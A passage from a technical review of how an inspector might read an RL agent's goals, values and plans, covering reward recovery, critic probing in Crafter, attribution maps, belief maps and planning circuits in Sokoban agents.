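The inspector also needs to know which policy the values describe. The formula above is for the optimal Q-function, but an actor-critic agent's critic estimates returns under the agent's own policy, so the inspector has to subtract the *average* value of the next state under that policy, not the best. Suppose an agent steps left or right at random. Its Q-value for "right" in cell 3 is 6.41, and the average value of cell 4 is 7.12. Subtracting 0.9 × 7.12 gives the correct reward of 0, but subtracting 0.9 times the best Q-value in cell 4, which is still 10, gives −2.59. According to Skalse and colleagues, if the policy is known, a mediocre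 agent's Q-values determine the reward just as well as optimal ones. But many critics store only V. From the V of an agent that always goes right, the inspector can recover the rewards for going right but learns nothing about the rewards for going left.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, for example, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train critics to estimate the chance that a language model will solve a math problem, given a partial solution. That chance depends on the model as well as the partial solution, since a strong model may recover from a bad start. Even GPT-5 gave poor estimates when it didn't have enough information about the model. Shan and colleagues therefore give their critic the model's size and recent average score. An inspector could mistake a low estimate for a sign that the partial solution is bad, when the critic may only be predicting that this model will fail.

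### Watching actions in several environments

Policies become much more informative if the inspector can change the environment. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Amin and Singh that an observer who can freely design environments and see the agent's optimal policy in each can determine the agent's reward function to any chosen precision. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Checking alignment takes even fewer environments. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built ones are enough to determine whether an agent is aligned, to within a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same states and reward function.

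But the agent has to act optimally for the same reward function in every test environment. A planner with an accurate model and plenty of time to search might do this. The "always right" policy would go right in any environment the tester built, so the tester would be fitting a reward function to a fixed habit.

### A capable policy contains a model of its world

Recovering a reward requires knowing where actions lead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an inspector can also learn this from a sufficiently capable agent's choices alone.

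Their agent takes a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then take that action". A goal can chain together up to $n$ sub-goals, and $n$ is its *depth*. If the agent's failure rate is $\delta$, its chance of success on every goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent must see the full state.

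The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose "right" works 70% of the time in some cell, but the inspector doesn't know this. The inspector gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. If its first action is "left", it must then try "right" in that cell 50 times and succeed at most $k$ times. If its first action is "right", it must succeed more than $k$ times. As the inspector raises $k$, an agent that never misjudges the odds bets on "more than $k$" up to $k$ = 34 and switches to "at most $k$" at 35. The inspector then divides 35 by 50 to estimate the success rate as 0.7.

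If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and $\hat{P}$ is the inspector's estimate, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P$ = 0.5, a depth of 51 and no failures, the bound is 0.1. At a depth of 501 it falls to about 0.03. Even a high failure rate, $\delta$ = 0.5, raises the bound only to 0.14 at a depth of 51.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. By contrast, a myopic agent, whose goals all concern the next state, can be optimal while its policy puts no limit on what the transition probabilities might be.

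Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomize and agents that can't see the full state. For agents that randomize, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two bets by coin toss already does at least half as well as possible, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also points out that, with limited observations, an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by working out which bet is likelier to win and then moving at random. The "world model" may therefore be no more than a good estimate of the odds, and the theorem doesn't establish that the agent plans with it.

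The theorem's main limitation for an inspector is that it takes the goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare it with two older problems. Planning starts from a model and a goal and produces a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a model and infers the goal. Their method starts from a policy and a goal and recovers the model, so it can't show what an agent is pursuing. It also doesn't apply to the corridor policy, which doesn't accept goals. If an agent does accept them, an inspector could extract its model and then use that model to interpret what the agent does when nobody gives it a goal. That interpretation would face the same ambiguity as any other attempt to infer a reward from actions.

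### Values can be harder to represent than policies

Q-values are therefore the best evidence about reward, if they are accurate. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to expect that they often won't be. They construct environments in which models have the lowest *representation complexity* (roughly, the size of the circuit or network needed to compute something), followed by optimal policies and then optimal values.

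In one of these environments, the state contains a logical formula and a row of true-or-false switches. The agent can give up at the start for a reward of 0.5, or set the switches one at a time and earn 1 if they make the formula true. The model is simple because each action sets one switch and computing the reward only requires checking the formula. But the best first move depends on whether any setting of the switches makes the formula true. Deciding that is NP-complete, so the optimal policy and values are both hard to represent.

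In a different environment, good actions are easier to compute than values. The state contains a logic circuit, the agent evaluates its gates one at a time, and the reward depends on the circuit's final output. The agent can choose any gate whose inputs are ready, but computing the value of the starting state requires working out the final output of the whole circuit. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can do this for every circuit.

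These environments are built to be difficult, so Feng and Zhong also ran tests on four common simulated control tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They trained an agent on each, then fitted networks of various sizes to its Q-values, its policy, the environment's transitions and the rewards. In every configuration, the networks fit the Q-values worst and the policy second worst.

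Shan and colleagues found something similar in language models. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between training runs. But critics that wrote out reasoning before giving an estimate improved with size. This fits the theory, which implies that a single pass through a network may not be enough computation, although ordinary training difficulties could also explain part of the pattern.

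The size of a network is a poor guide to how easily a person can understand it. The corridor's Q-table is more complicated than "always right" and tells a reader much more, while a policy that fits in a small network may still be unreadable. What representation complexity does affect is accuracy, and recovering a reward from Q-values depends heavily on that. Rewards were among the easiest things to fit in the control tasks, so a planner that stores its own reward predictions may spare the inspector the subtraction altogether. (Even an exact reward function would not show which outcome an agent expects its actions to bring about.)

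## Read a learned value function

Anyone can read the corridor critic's four numbers. The critic in a modern agent is a neural network, and an inspector would learn very little from reading its weights. But the network still turns any state into a single number, so an inspector can make up states that differ in one respect and compare their values. Few researchers work this way. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that methods for finding input changes that would change the output are under-represented.

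### Edit one feature and compare the values

The inspector starts with a claim about what the critic has learned, for example that treasure behind a locked door adds value only if the agent has the key. They collect states from real play, make copies of each one, and edit a single feature in each copy. Before running the critic, they write down which copy should get the highest value. Then they run the critic on all the copies, without further training, and count how often the values are in the predicted order. They should also record how much the value changes with each edit, because a critic can rank states correctly and still get their values badly wrong.

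The inspector has to make the prediction before seeing the values, because it is easy to explain any set of values afterwards. The success rate means little without the chance rate, which is how often a critic with random outputs would pass. If the inspector predicts which of two copies gets the higher value, the chance rate is 50%. It is 25% for predicting the highest of four, and about 4% for predicting the exact order of all four.

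### What a critic learned in Crafter

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) applies this procedure to Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. Each point of health gained adds 0.1 to the reward, and each point lost subtracts 0.1. Every episode has a new map, and the agent sees only its surroundings.

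The agent is an actor-critic trained with PPO. Naderi and colleagues froze it after 10 billion steps and ran it for 10,000 episodes to collect states. For the diamond test, they took the state just before the agent mined its first diamond in each episode, when it was facing the diamond and carrying the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. They made four versions of each state, with and without the pickaxe, and with the diamonds either left in place or replaced by stone. They predicted that the version with both the pickaxe and the diamonds would get the highest value.

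| Test | Predicted result | States or pairs | Success rate | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe beats the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe beats the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe plant beats unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | Visible water adds most when health and the agent's water level are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
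| Food | A visible cow adds most when health and the agent's food level are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |
| Inventory | Late-game items lower the value of both an early and a late scene | 10,000 | 89.06% | 25% |

Naderi and colleagues don't report chance rates, so the last column gives the rates for a critic whose outputs are random and independent. In the water and food tests, the added value must be the largest of four and also positive, which has a probability of 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%. The inventory figure is the least certain, because a critic that responded to late-game items in the same arbitrary direction in both scenes would pass half the time.

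All six results are far above chance. The water test fails mainly on the comparison between health levels. When health was low, the critic added more value for visible water if the agent was thirsty than if it had plenty of water in 98% of states. But when the agent was thirsty, the critic added more value for water at low health than at full health in only 86% of states.

Naderi and colleagues ran the inventory test because the critic's values were very high at the start of an episode, then fell to nearly zero as the agent completed achievements. The agent has no memory, so it can't count what it has already done. Its inventory is a good substitute, because an agent that carries an iron pickaxe has already earned most of the available rewards. When they put late-game items into an early scene, the value usually dropped.

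This makes some edits hard to interpret. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, but the critic typically gives a scene with stone a lower value if the agent has that pickaxe. The pickaxe lets the agent mine stone, but it is also evidence that the agent has already collected some of the episode's rewards. For common materials such as stone, the second effect is larger.

The diamond ordering also has a loophole. Here are two invented critics that both pass it:

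| State | Critic that adds up useful things | Critic that has learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Diamond only | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first critic adds 0.4 for a diamond whether or not the agent can mine it. The second adds 0.8 if the agent has the pickaxe and nothing if it doesn't. The Crafter agent's critic probably doesn't work like the first, since extra items tend to lower the value. But an inspector could rule the first out directly by comparing how much the diamond adds with and without the pickaxe.

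The diamond states all come from moments when the agent was about to succeed, so they don't show what value the critic assigns to a diamond on the far side of the map. The results also come from a single training run, and another run might produce a critic that values states differently.

### Why the agent walked into lava

The agent ended 69% of the 10,000 episodes by entering lava. The rate was 78% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64% in the rest. The critic's values helped to explain this. In 72% of the states just before the agent entered lava, the value was negative, meaning the critic predicted more loss than gain from carrying on. In 99% of those states, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below out of 9, so it was likely to start losing health soon.

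A starving agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health it loses, while lava ends the episode at once without any penalty. Recovering lost health doesn't fully make up for losing it, because the gain comes later. With the discount of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. An agent with no achievements left to collect can therefore do better by dying in lava. The reward function is enough to explain this behavior, though Naderi and colleagues call states with negative values "depressed".

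They then trained another agent with an extra penalty of 2 for any kind of death. This agent did not end its episodes in lava on purpose, and it did significantly better at the two hardest tasks, collecting a diamond and eating a plant.

The critic's values led to a useful correction of the reward, but the study doesn't show that they caused the lava deaths. Only the actor chooses actions, though the critic could have contributed during training through the update described earlier. If the value at the edge of the lava is −0.3, stepping in gives $\delta$ = 0 + 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3, so the update makes that step more likely. To test this, an experimenter could train an agent whose critic can't output negative values and see whether it dies in lava less often. The effect of the death penalty doesn't show whether the critic contributed, since an agent that was merely careless near lava would also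 have learned to avoid it once dying reduced its reward by 2.

### Attribution maps suggest what to test

An ordering can test only an idea that somebody already has. If the Crafter critic also responded to something nobody thought to edit, none of the six tests would reveal it. Researchers have long looked for such things with *attribution maps*, also called saliency maps, which are heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output.

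The maps are easy to overinterpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on the maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, so many people inferred that agents learn to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap.

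In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, which hurt the agent's performance to different degrees but hardly changed the maps. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but can't explain it on their own.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further. They used attribution to find features, then edited the network to test them. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game where it must dodge buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay. Hilton and colleagues calculated how much each feature in a hidden layer raised or lowered that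 value. Coins generally raised it, and buzzsaws and enemies lowered it.

The method also exposed brief mistakes. In one frame the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

Hilton and colleagues then removed the buzzsaw feature from the network's weights. The agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Because the edit was to a layer that the actor and critic share, it shows that the feature affects behavior, but not that it does so through the value function.

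Even a correct attribution can look strange. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the end of the level should add 2% to the value, the network can reach that total by adding 1% for each, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. The second option makes the wall look like a sign of lower reward. The attributions also can't show whether the critic would value a coin anywhere else.

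The features may have been readable only because the training levels were so varied. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the features interpretable when the network was trained on 100,000 levels, but only 4% to 53% when it was trained on 100. With 100 levels, the estimated value also rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left. Hilton and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and consider the link between variety and readability highly unproven.

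More recent work gives attribution a firmer mathematical basis by using *Shapley values*, from game theory. The method reveals the features of a state in every possible order, records how much the output changes as each one appears, and averages the changes for each feature. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between using Shapley values to explain the agent's choice of action, the return it actually gets, and its prediction of that return. They argue that earlier studies often confused the three. A critic's output is a prediction, so an attribution for it doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

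Shapley values can fail to reveal the kind of rule that the diamond test is meant to detect. In the invented example above, suppose the starting point is the state with neither object. For the critic that has learned the rule, the diamond adds 0 if it appears before the pickaxe and 0.8 if it appears after, which averages to 0.4. The pickaxe adds −0.2 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears second, which averages to 0.2. The other critic gives the same two averages, even though it would value a diamond that the agent can't mine.

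### A value is not a preference

A critic's value combines how much reward an outcome brings with how likely the outcome is under the agent's current policy. If a diamond adds 0.35 to the value, the agent could be collecting such diamonds 35% of the time for a reward of 1, or every time for a reward of 0.35. If the agent never learned to collect diamonds, an accurate critic would give them no value, however large the reward.

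A high value also doesn't show whether something is a goal or a step towards one. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, trained agents on Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. They then fitted a weighted sum of features to the agents' values. The largest weight was for having the passenger in the taxi, although the agents earn their reward for dropping the passenger off.

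If the values are exact and the environment is known, an inspector can sometimes recover the reward by subtracting the expected future value, as described earlier. But a single value still does not show which future the agent expects.

### Belief maps record the expected future

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, give the example of an agent at a fork in a path. The agent goes up or down, and on either branch it then chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, with no discounting. Going up and going down both have a Q-value of 2, so someone who sees only that number can't tell which way the agent will go. Yau and colleagues conclude that when a task has more than one optimal policy, no method applied after training can recover the future the agent expects.

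The conclusion is too strong if the inspector has the full Q-table and knows where each action leads. On either branch, the Q-values of the next two actions are 2 and 1, so a value-based agent will take the action with value 2. The inspector can predict everything except the first move, which depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, there is no single expected future to recover. In the corridor, no two actions tie, so the Q-table and the layout determine the whole route.

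The argument is stronger when an agent's training gave it the wrong expectations. Suppose a blackjack agent earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it assigns a value of −0.2 to taking another card. It might expect to lose 60% of the time and win 40%, or to lose 20% and draw 80%. Simulating the game with a fair deck would show the likely outcomes, but not what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. It stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the risk of going over 21.

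Their remedy is a *belief map*, which the agent learns alongside its Q-values. For each state and action, the map $H(s,a)$ stores how often the agent expects to take every possible action in every possible state afterwards, with later visits discounted. After each step, the agent updates the map in the same way as its Q-table:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,H(s,a) + \eta\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',b^*)\right)$$

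Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ adds one visit for the step the agent just took, and $b^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state.

In the trained corridor agent, the map for "left" in cell 3 contains 1 for that step, 0.9 for "right" in cell 2, 0.81 for "right" in cell 3 and 0.729 for "right" in cell 4. An inspector can see the wrong turn and the route back. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value. Only the last step earns a reward, so the Q-value is 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. Yau and colleagues prove that the sum equals the Q-value throughout training if the map and the Q-table both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. The two tables then receive matching updates at every step.

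The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because their starting weights are random. The maps still looked sensible in Taxi and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. In one Taxi state they showed two equally good routes, the same kind of tie as at the fork. But belief maps can get very large. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so a complete table would need 9 million entries.

Other methods split the value by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo et al., 2025) trains a separate predictor to estimate the reward at each future step. For "right" in cell 1 of the corridor, it would replace the value of 7.29 with the sequence 0, 0, 0, 10, which shows both the size of the prize and how far away it is. The predictor learns what the policy leads to without using the agent's own estimates, so it works on an agent that has finished training,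 but its results may differ from what the agent's critic predicts. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du et al., 2024) instead modifies the agent's own value estimator to output the next several rewards.

### Split the value by reward component

Designers often build a reward by adding several parts. For a simulated moon lander, these might include a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing and a small charge for fuel. If $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of each part, then the Q-values add up in the same way:

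$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses this to give a critic one output per part. Its method, SAC-D, adapts SAC, an actor-critic algorithm in which the actor learns by adjusting its actions to raise the critic's Q-value. A simple version of SAC-D performed worse than ordinary SAC, but after two technical changes it performed about as well across eight control tasks.

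A part with a large value may have little effect on what the agent does. If the lander will get about 50 points for staying upright whichever engine it fires, those 50 points don't affect which engine it chooses. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure each part's *influence*, which is how much training's push on the action would change without that part.

In one example, a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the reward, the predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero, and the robot often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01 and then gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made more progress early on. This experiment changed one part of what the actor was optimizing and measured the resulting behavior. The Crafter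 study lacks this kind of evidence.

Separate values also make errors easier to find. The lander's predictions for the landing bonus were wrong near the end of each episode. The simulator gave the bonus many steps after touchdown, and nothing in the agent's observations changed in between. Adding a timer fixed most of the problem. The critic also sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, although the crash component could only be zero or negative, and a single total would have hidden that mistake.

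The method shows how the agent's predictions relate to the parts that the designer wrote down. If the agent learned another goal in training, that goal won't have its own output. The values also describe only the current policy, so they don't show what the agent would do if someone changed the weights and retrained it. They reveal less about behavior when the actor learns from the returns it received, as it partly does in PPO, than when it directly follows the critic's Q-values.

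### A critic that sees only part of the state

Even a critic with a simple, readable formula can be badly wrong. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies an agent that observes a single number and tries to keep it near zero by controlling it. A second number, which the agent never observes, continually affects the first. The penalty at each moment depends on the square of the observed number and the square of the control effort. The critic estimates future penalties using a constant, the observed number and its square, which is the correct form for this problem.

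Under the best policy available to the agent, the coefficient on the square of the observed number, or *curvature*, should be 1.11, but the critic learns 16.7. If the observed number moves from 0 to 2, the predicted future cost rises by 66.8 instead of 4.44.

In the long run, the hidden number adds back as much motion as the agent's control removes, so the observed number drifts almost as if nobody were controlling it, and large values tend to persist. The critic has no term for the hidden number, so training attributes the persistent cost to the observed number and makes the critic's curvature in that number much too large.

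The actor then learns to correct deviations far too strongly. The best correction strength is 1.65, but the average update keeps increasing it until it reaches 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than under the best available policy. Gözel started six training runs at the best setting, and all six moved away from it.

An ordering test would miss the error. The critic correctly ranks every state closer to zero above every state farther away, so it would score 100% even with a curvature 15 times too large.

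Using more of the observed costs before relying on the critic's own estimate fixed the problem. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls this balance. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.98 to 0.99 removed most of the excess cost. Experiments with PPO agents followed the same pattern. Giving these agents the last 32 observations made little difference, although those observations contained enough information to estimate the hidden number.

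The Crafter agent also sees only part of its world and has no memory, and Naderi and colleagues trained it with $\lambda$ at 0.8. Its critic may or may not have the same distortion, because the safe setting of $\lambda$ depends on how long hidden influences last, and Crafter is a very different problem from Gözel's. An inspector can check by grouping similar observations, averaging the returns that followed them, and comparing those averages with the critic's values. In Gözel's problem, this would give a curvature close to 1.11 and expose the error.

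## Read a learned policy

A policy network returns only action probabilities, without the rating of the state that a critic provides. To find out what goal the network has learned, an inspector has to look at its *activations*, the numbers its hidden layers compute when turning an observation into an action.

### Probes need a causal test

The usual tool is a *linear probe*. The inspector picks a concept, such as "the next box on this square will go left", runs the agent, records its activations and labels each recording with the correct answer. They then fit a weight vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. Given activations $g$, the probe picks the answer with the highest score $w_k^\top g$. If it does well on new episodes, the activations contain the information in a simple form.

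The agent may still not use that information. Suppose a corridor network receives its position as four inputs, with a 1 for the cell it is in and a 0 for the others. A linear probe with weights 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 would give the exact value of each cell, even if the network ignores its inputs and always goes right. The probe would have learned those values from its labels. Comparing it with a baseline probe that sees only the raw observation helps to catch such cases.

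The stronger check is to change the activations and watch what the agent does. For learned models of environments, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to produce the whole intended sequence of events and to have a different effect from random edits and edits toward the wrong target. The same standard makes sense for policies.

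### A Sokoban agent that plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both steps to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. It has no explicit model of the game and no built-in search. Its DRC network has three recurrent layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers per square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*.

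Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would store the plan square by square. They defined two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so they ran it for 3,000 episodes and filled in the labels afterwards.

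Most squares never see another push, so a box probe that always answered "never" would be right about nine times in ten. Bush and colleagues therefore used *macro F1*, which weighs missed cases against false alarms for each answer and then averages the five results. A probe that always answered "never" would score only about 0.19. These are the scores on 1,000 new episodes:

| Concept and probe input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
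|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's movement, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's movement, 3×3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes, 3×3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is a weak comparison because its input doesn't include the walls next to a square. Widening the input to nine squares doubled the baseline's score but added at most 0.08 to the other scores, so the agent seems to store most of what it has computed about a square at that square.

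Bush and colleagues also tested the rival idea that the agent stores a list of its next moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action between 1 and 10 steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes on the raw board, so the researchers rejected the idea.

Decoding every square at once gives a map of arrows, which usually traces connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer but workable route replaced the first one. These are hand-picked examples on specially designed levels, so they suggest how the agent plans but don't show how often it plans this way.

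### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the plan affects what the agent does, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector for answer $k$ to the activations at a square, $g' = g + w_k$, which raises the probe's score for that answer there. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the vector for "never" at squares along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

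| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size worked surprisingly often, probably because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The trained probes therefore have a modest effect on box routes at layer 1, but a clear one at layer 3.

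In another set of 200 levels, the obvious move is to push a box onto a nearby target, but this seals off a corridor with another box inside. The agent solves none of these levels if it has to move at once. It solves the vast majority if it first has to stand still for a few steps, each of which gives it three extra ticks. Bush and colleagues could replace this thinking time by writing part of the right plan into the agent's activations. Not every version worked (at layer 2, edits to the box's direction did no better than random vectors), but those that did made the agent better at its task, which is hard to explain as the effect of merely disturbing the activations.

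In ordinary levels, the decoded plan predicted the agent's eventual actions better after the agent had stood still for five steps. During training, the probe scores also rose around when the agent began to benefit from thinking time. That timing is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many things improve together early in training.

### Reading the planning algorithm from the weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies another DRC network for Sokoban, without using probes. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and found that many have a plain meaning. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They call the 59 channels that hold the plan *path channels*.

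The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. Suppose a target lies four squares to the right of a box. The network detects both objects and activates the "box right" channel near each. Small grids of weights, called *plan-extension kernels*, then extend the route one square at a time, rightward from the box and leftward from the target, until the two segments meet. Other kernels turn a route around a corner, but their weights are smaller, so routes run straight where possible.

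Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels pass back along a blocked route. This erases the route and lets an alternative emerge. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at one wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When they set the weights behind this competition to zero, both routes stayed active.

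The kernels amount to part of a model of how boxes move, although training never asked for one. (The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover this agent, because it takes no goal as an input.)

How much does the description explain? Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way cost 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cost 41.3%. They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action:

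| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the chosen action | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

The agent-movement score is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a probe that predicts well can still be ineffective for changing behavior.

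The description also led to a fix. The agent had trained on small boards, and on a larger zigzag level its plan faded before it reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 raised the largest such level the agent could solve from 15-by-15 to 25-by-25.

Taufeeque and colleagues still couldn't label 21 channels, and they can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Sometimes a small change to an obstacle changes the plan for no apparent reason. But the main features of the algorithm also appeared in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights, so the algorithm isn't an accident of one training run. We don't know whether another design or game would produce anything as readable.

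### Does a policy contain its own value estimate?

The Sokoban network chooses between plans using its path channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues compare to a Q-function. Targets produce positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones. Both spread along routes, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activation.

The activations are an odd sort of Q-function, though, because they don't record a route's length. The agent loses 0.1 reward per step, so a longer route should get a lower value. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the kernels finish it first. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two half-built plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still missing. The network chose the longer plan, although the six extra pushes lose 0.6 reward. When they left three squares missing from the longer plan and two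 from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

So the network has an internal signal that ranks and rejects plans but doesn't estimate reward. An inspector who probed for expected return might still have found it, because the length of a finished plan helps predict the remaining reward. The inspector would then have been wrong to conclude that the agent chooses plans by their expected return. The network also has a value output, which draws on the same memory as its policy output. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the value output counts the active squares in the plan.

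A cleaner test needs a policy that shares nothing with a critic. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, a project by Dumas, Laurito and colleagues posted on an AI alignment forum, mostly studied a Pong agent with separate policy and critic networks. They first tried to find the value without labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so they recorded a network's activations for the same moment from both players' sides and trained a linear probe to give two outputs that sum to zero. A second term in the training objective kept the probe from always outputting zero.

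The method worked in the late layers of the critic. In the policy network, it picked up features for which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These features also flip when the players swap sides, so the method can't easily separate them from value. Dumas and colleagues could find value in the policy network only by training a probe on the critic's outputs.

That is weak evidence that the policy has its own value estimate. The ball's position is already a good predictor of who will score, so the probe may have computed its estimate from position features, like the corridor probe above. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration. They didn't measure how closely any probe matched the true values or test whether the policy uses them.

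Later work on language models found values that were easy to decode but had little influence on behavior. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) tested three models on navigating a 5-by-5 grid in which they could see only the neighboring cells. A probe learned to rank the four moves by the remaining distance to the goal, given what the model had seen so far. At 34% to 58% of decision points, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened at no more than 2%.

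Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues had more success with an edit learned by comparing activations when a cell was free and when it was blocked. They interpret the gap as the model failing to use values it represents. But the map was also very easy to decode, and they compared the probe with a simple distance rule instead of a probe on the raw observation. The probe may therefore be computing some of the values itself.

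### Distilling a policy into readable rules

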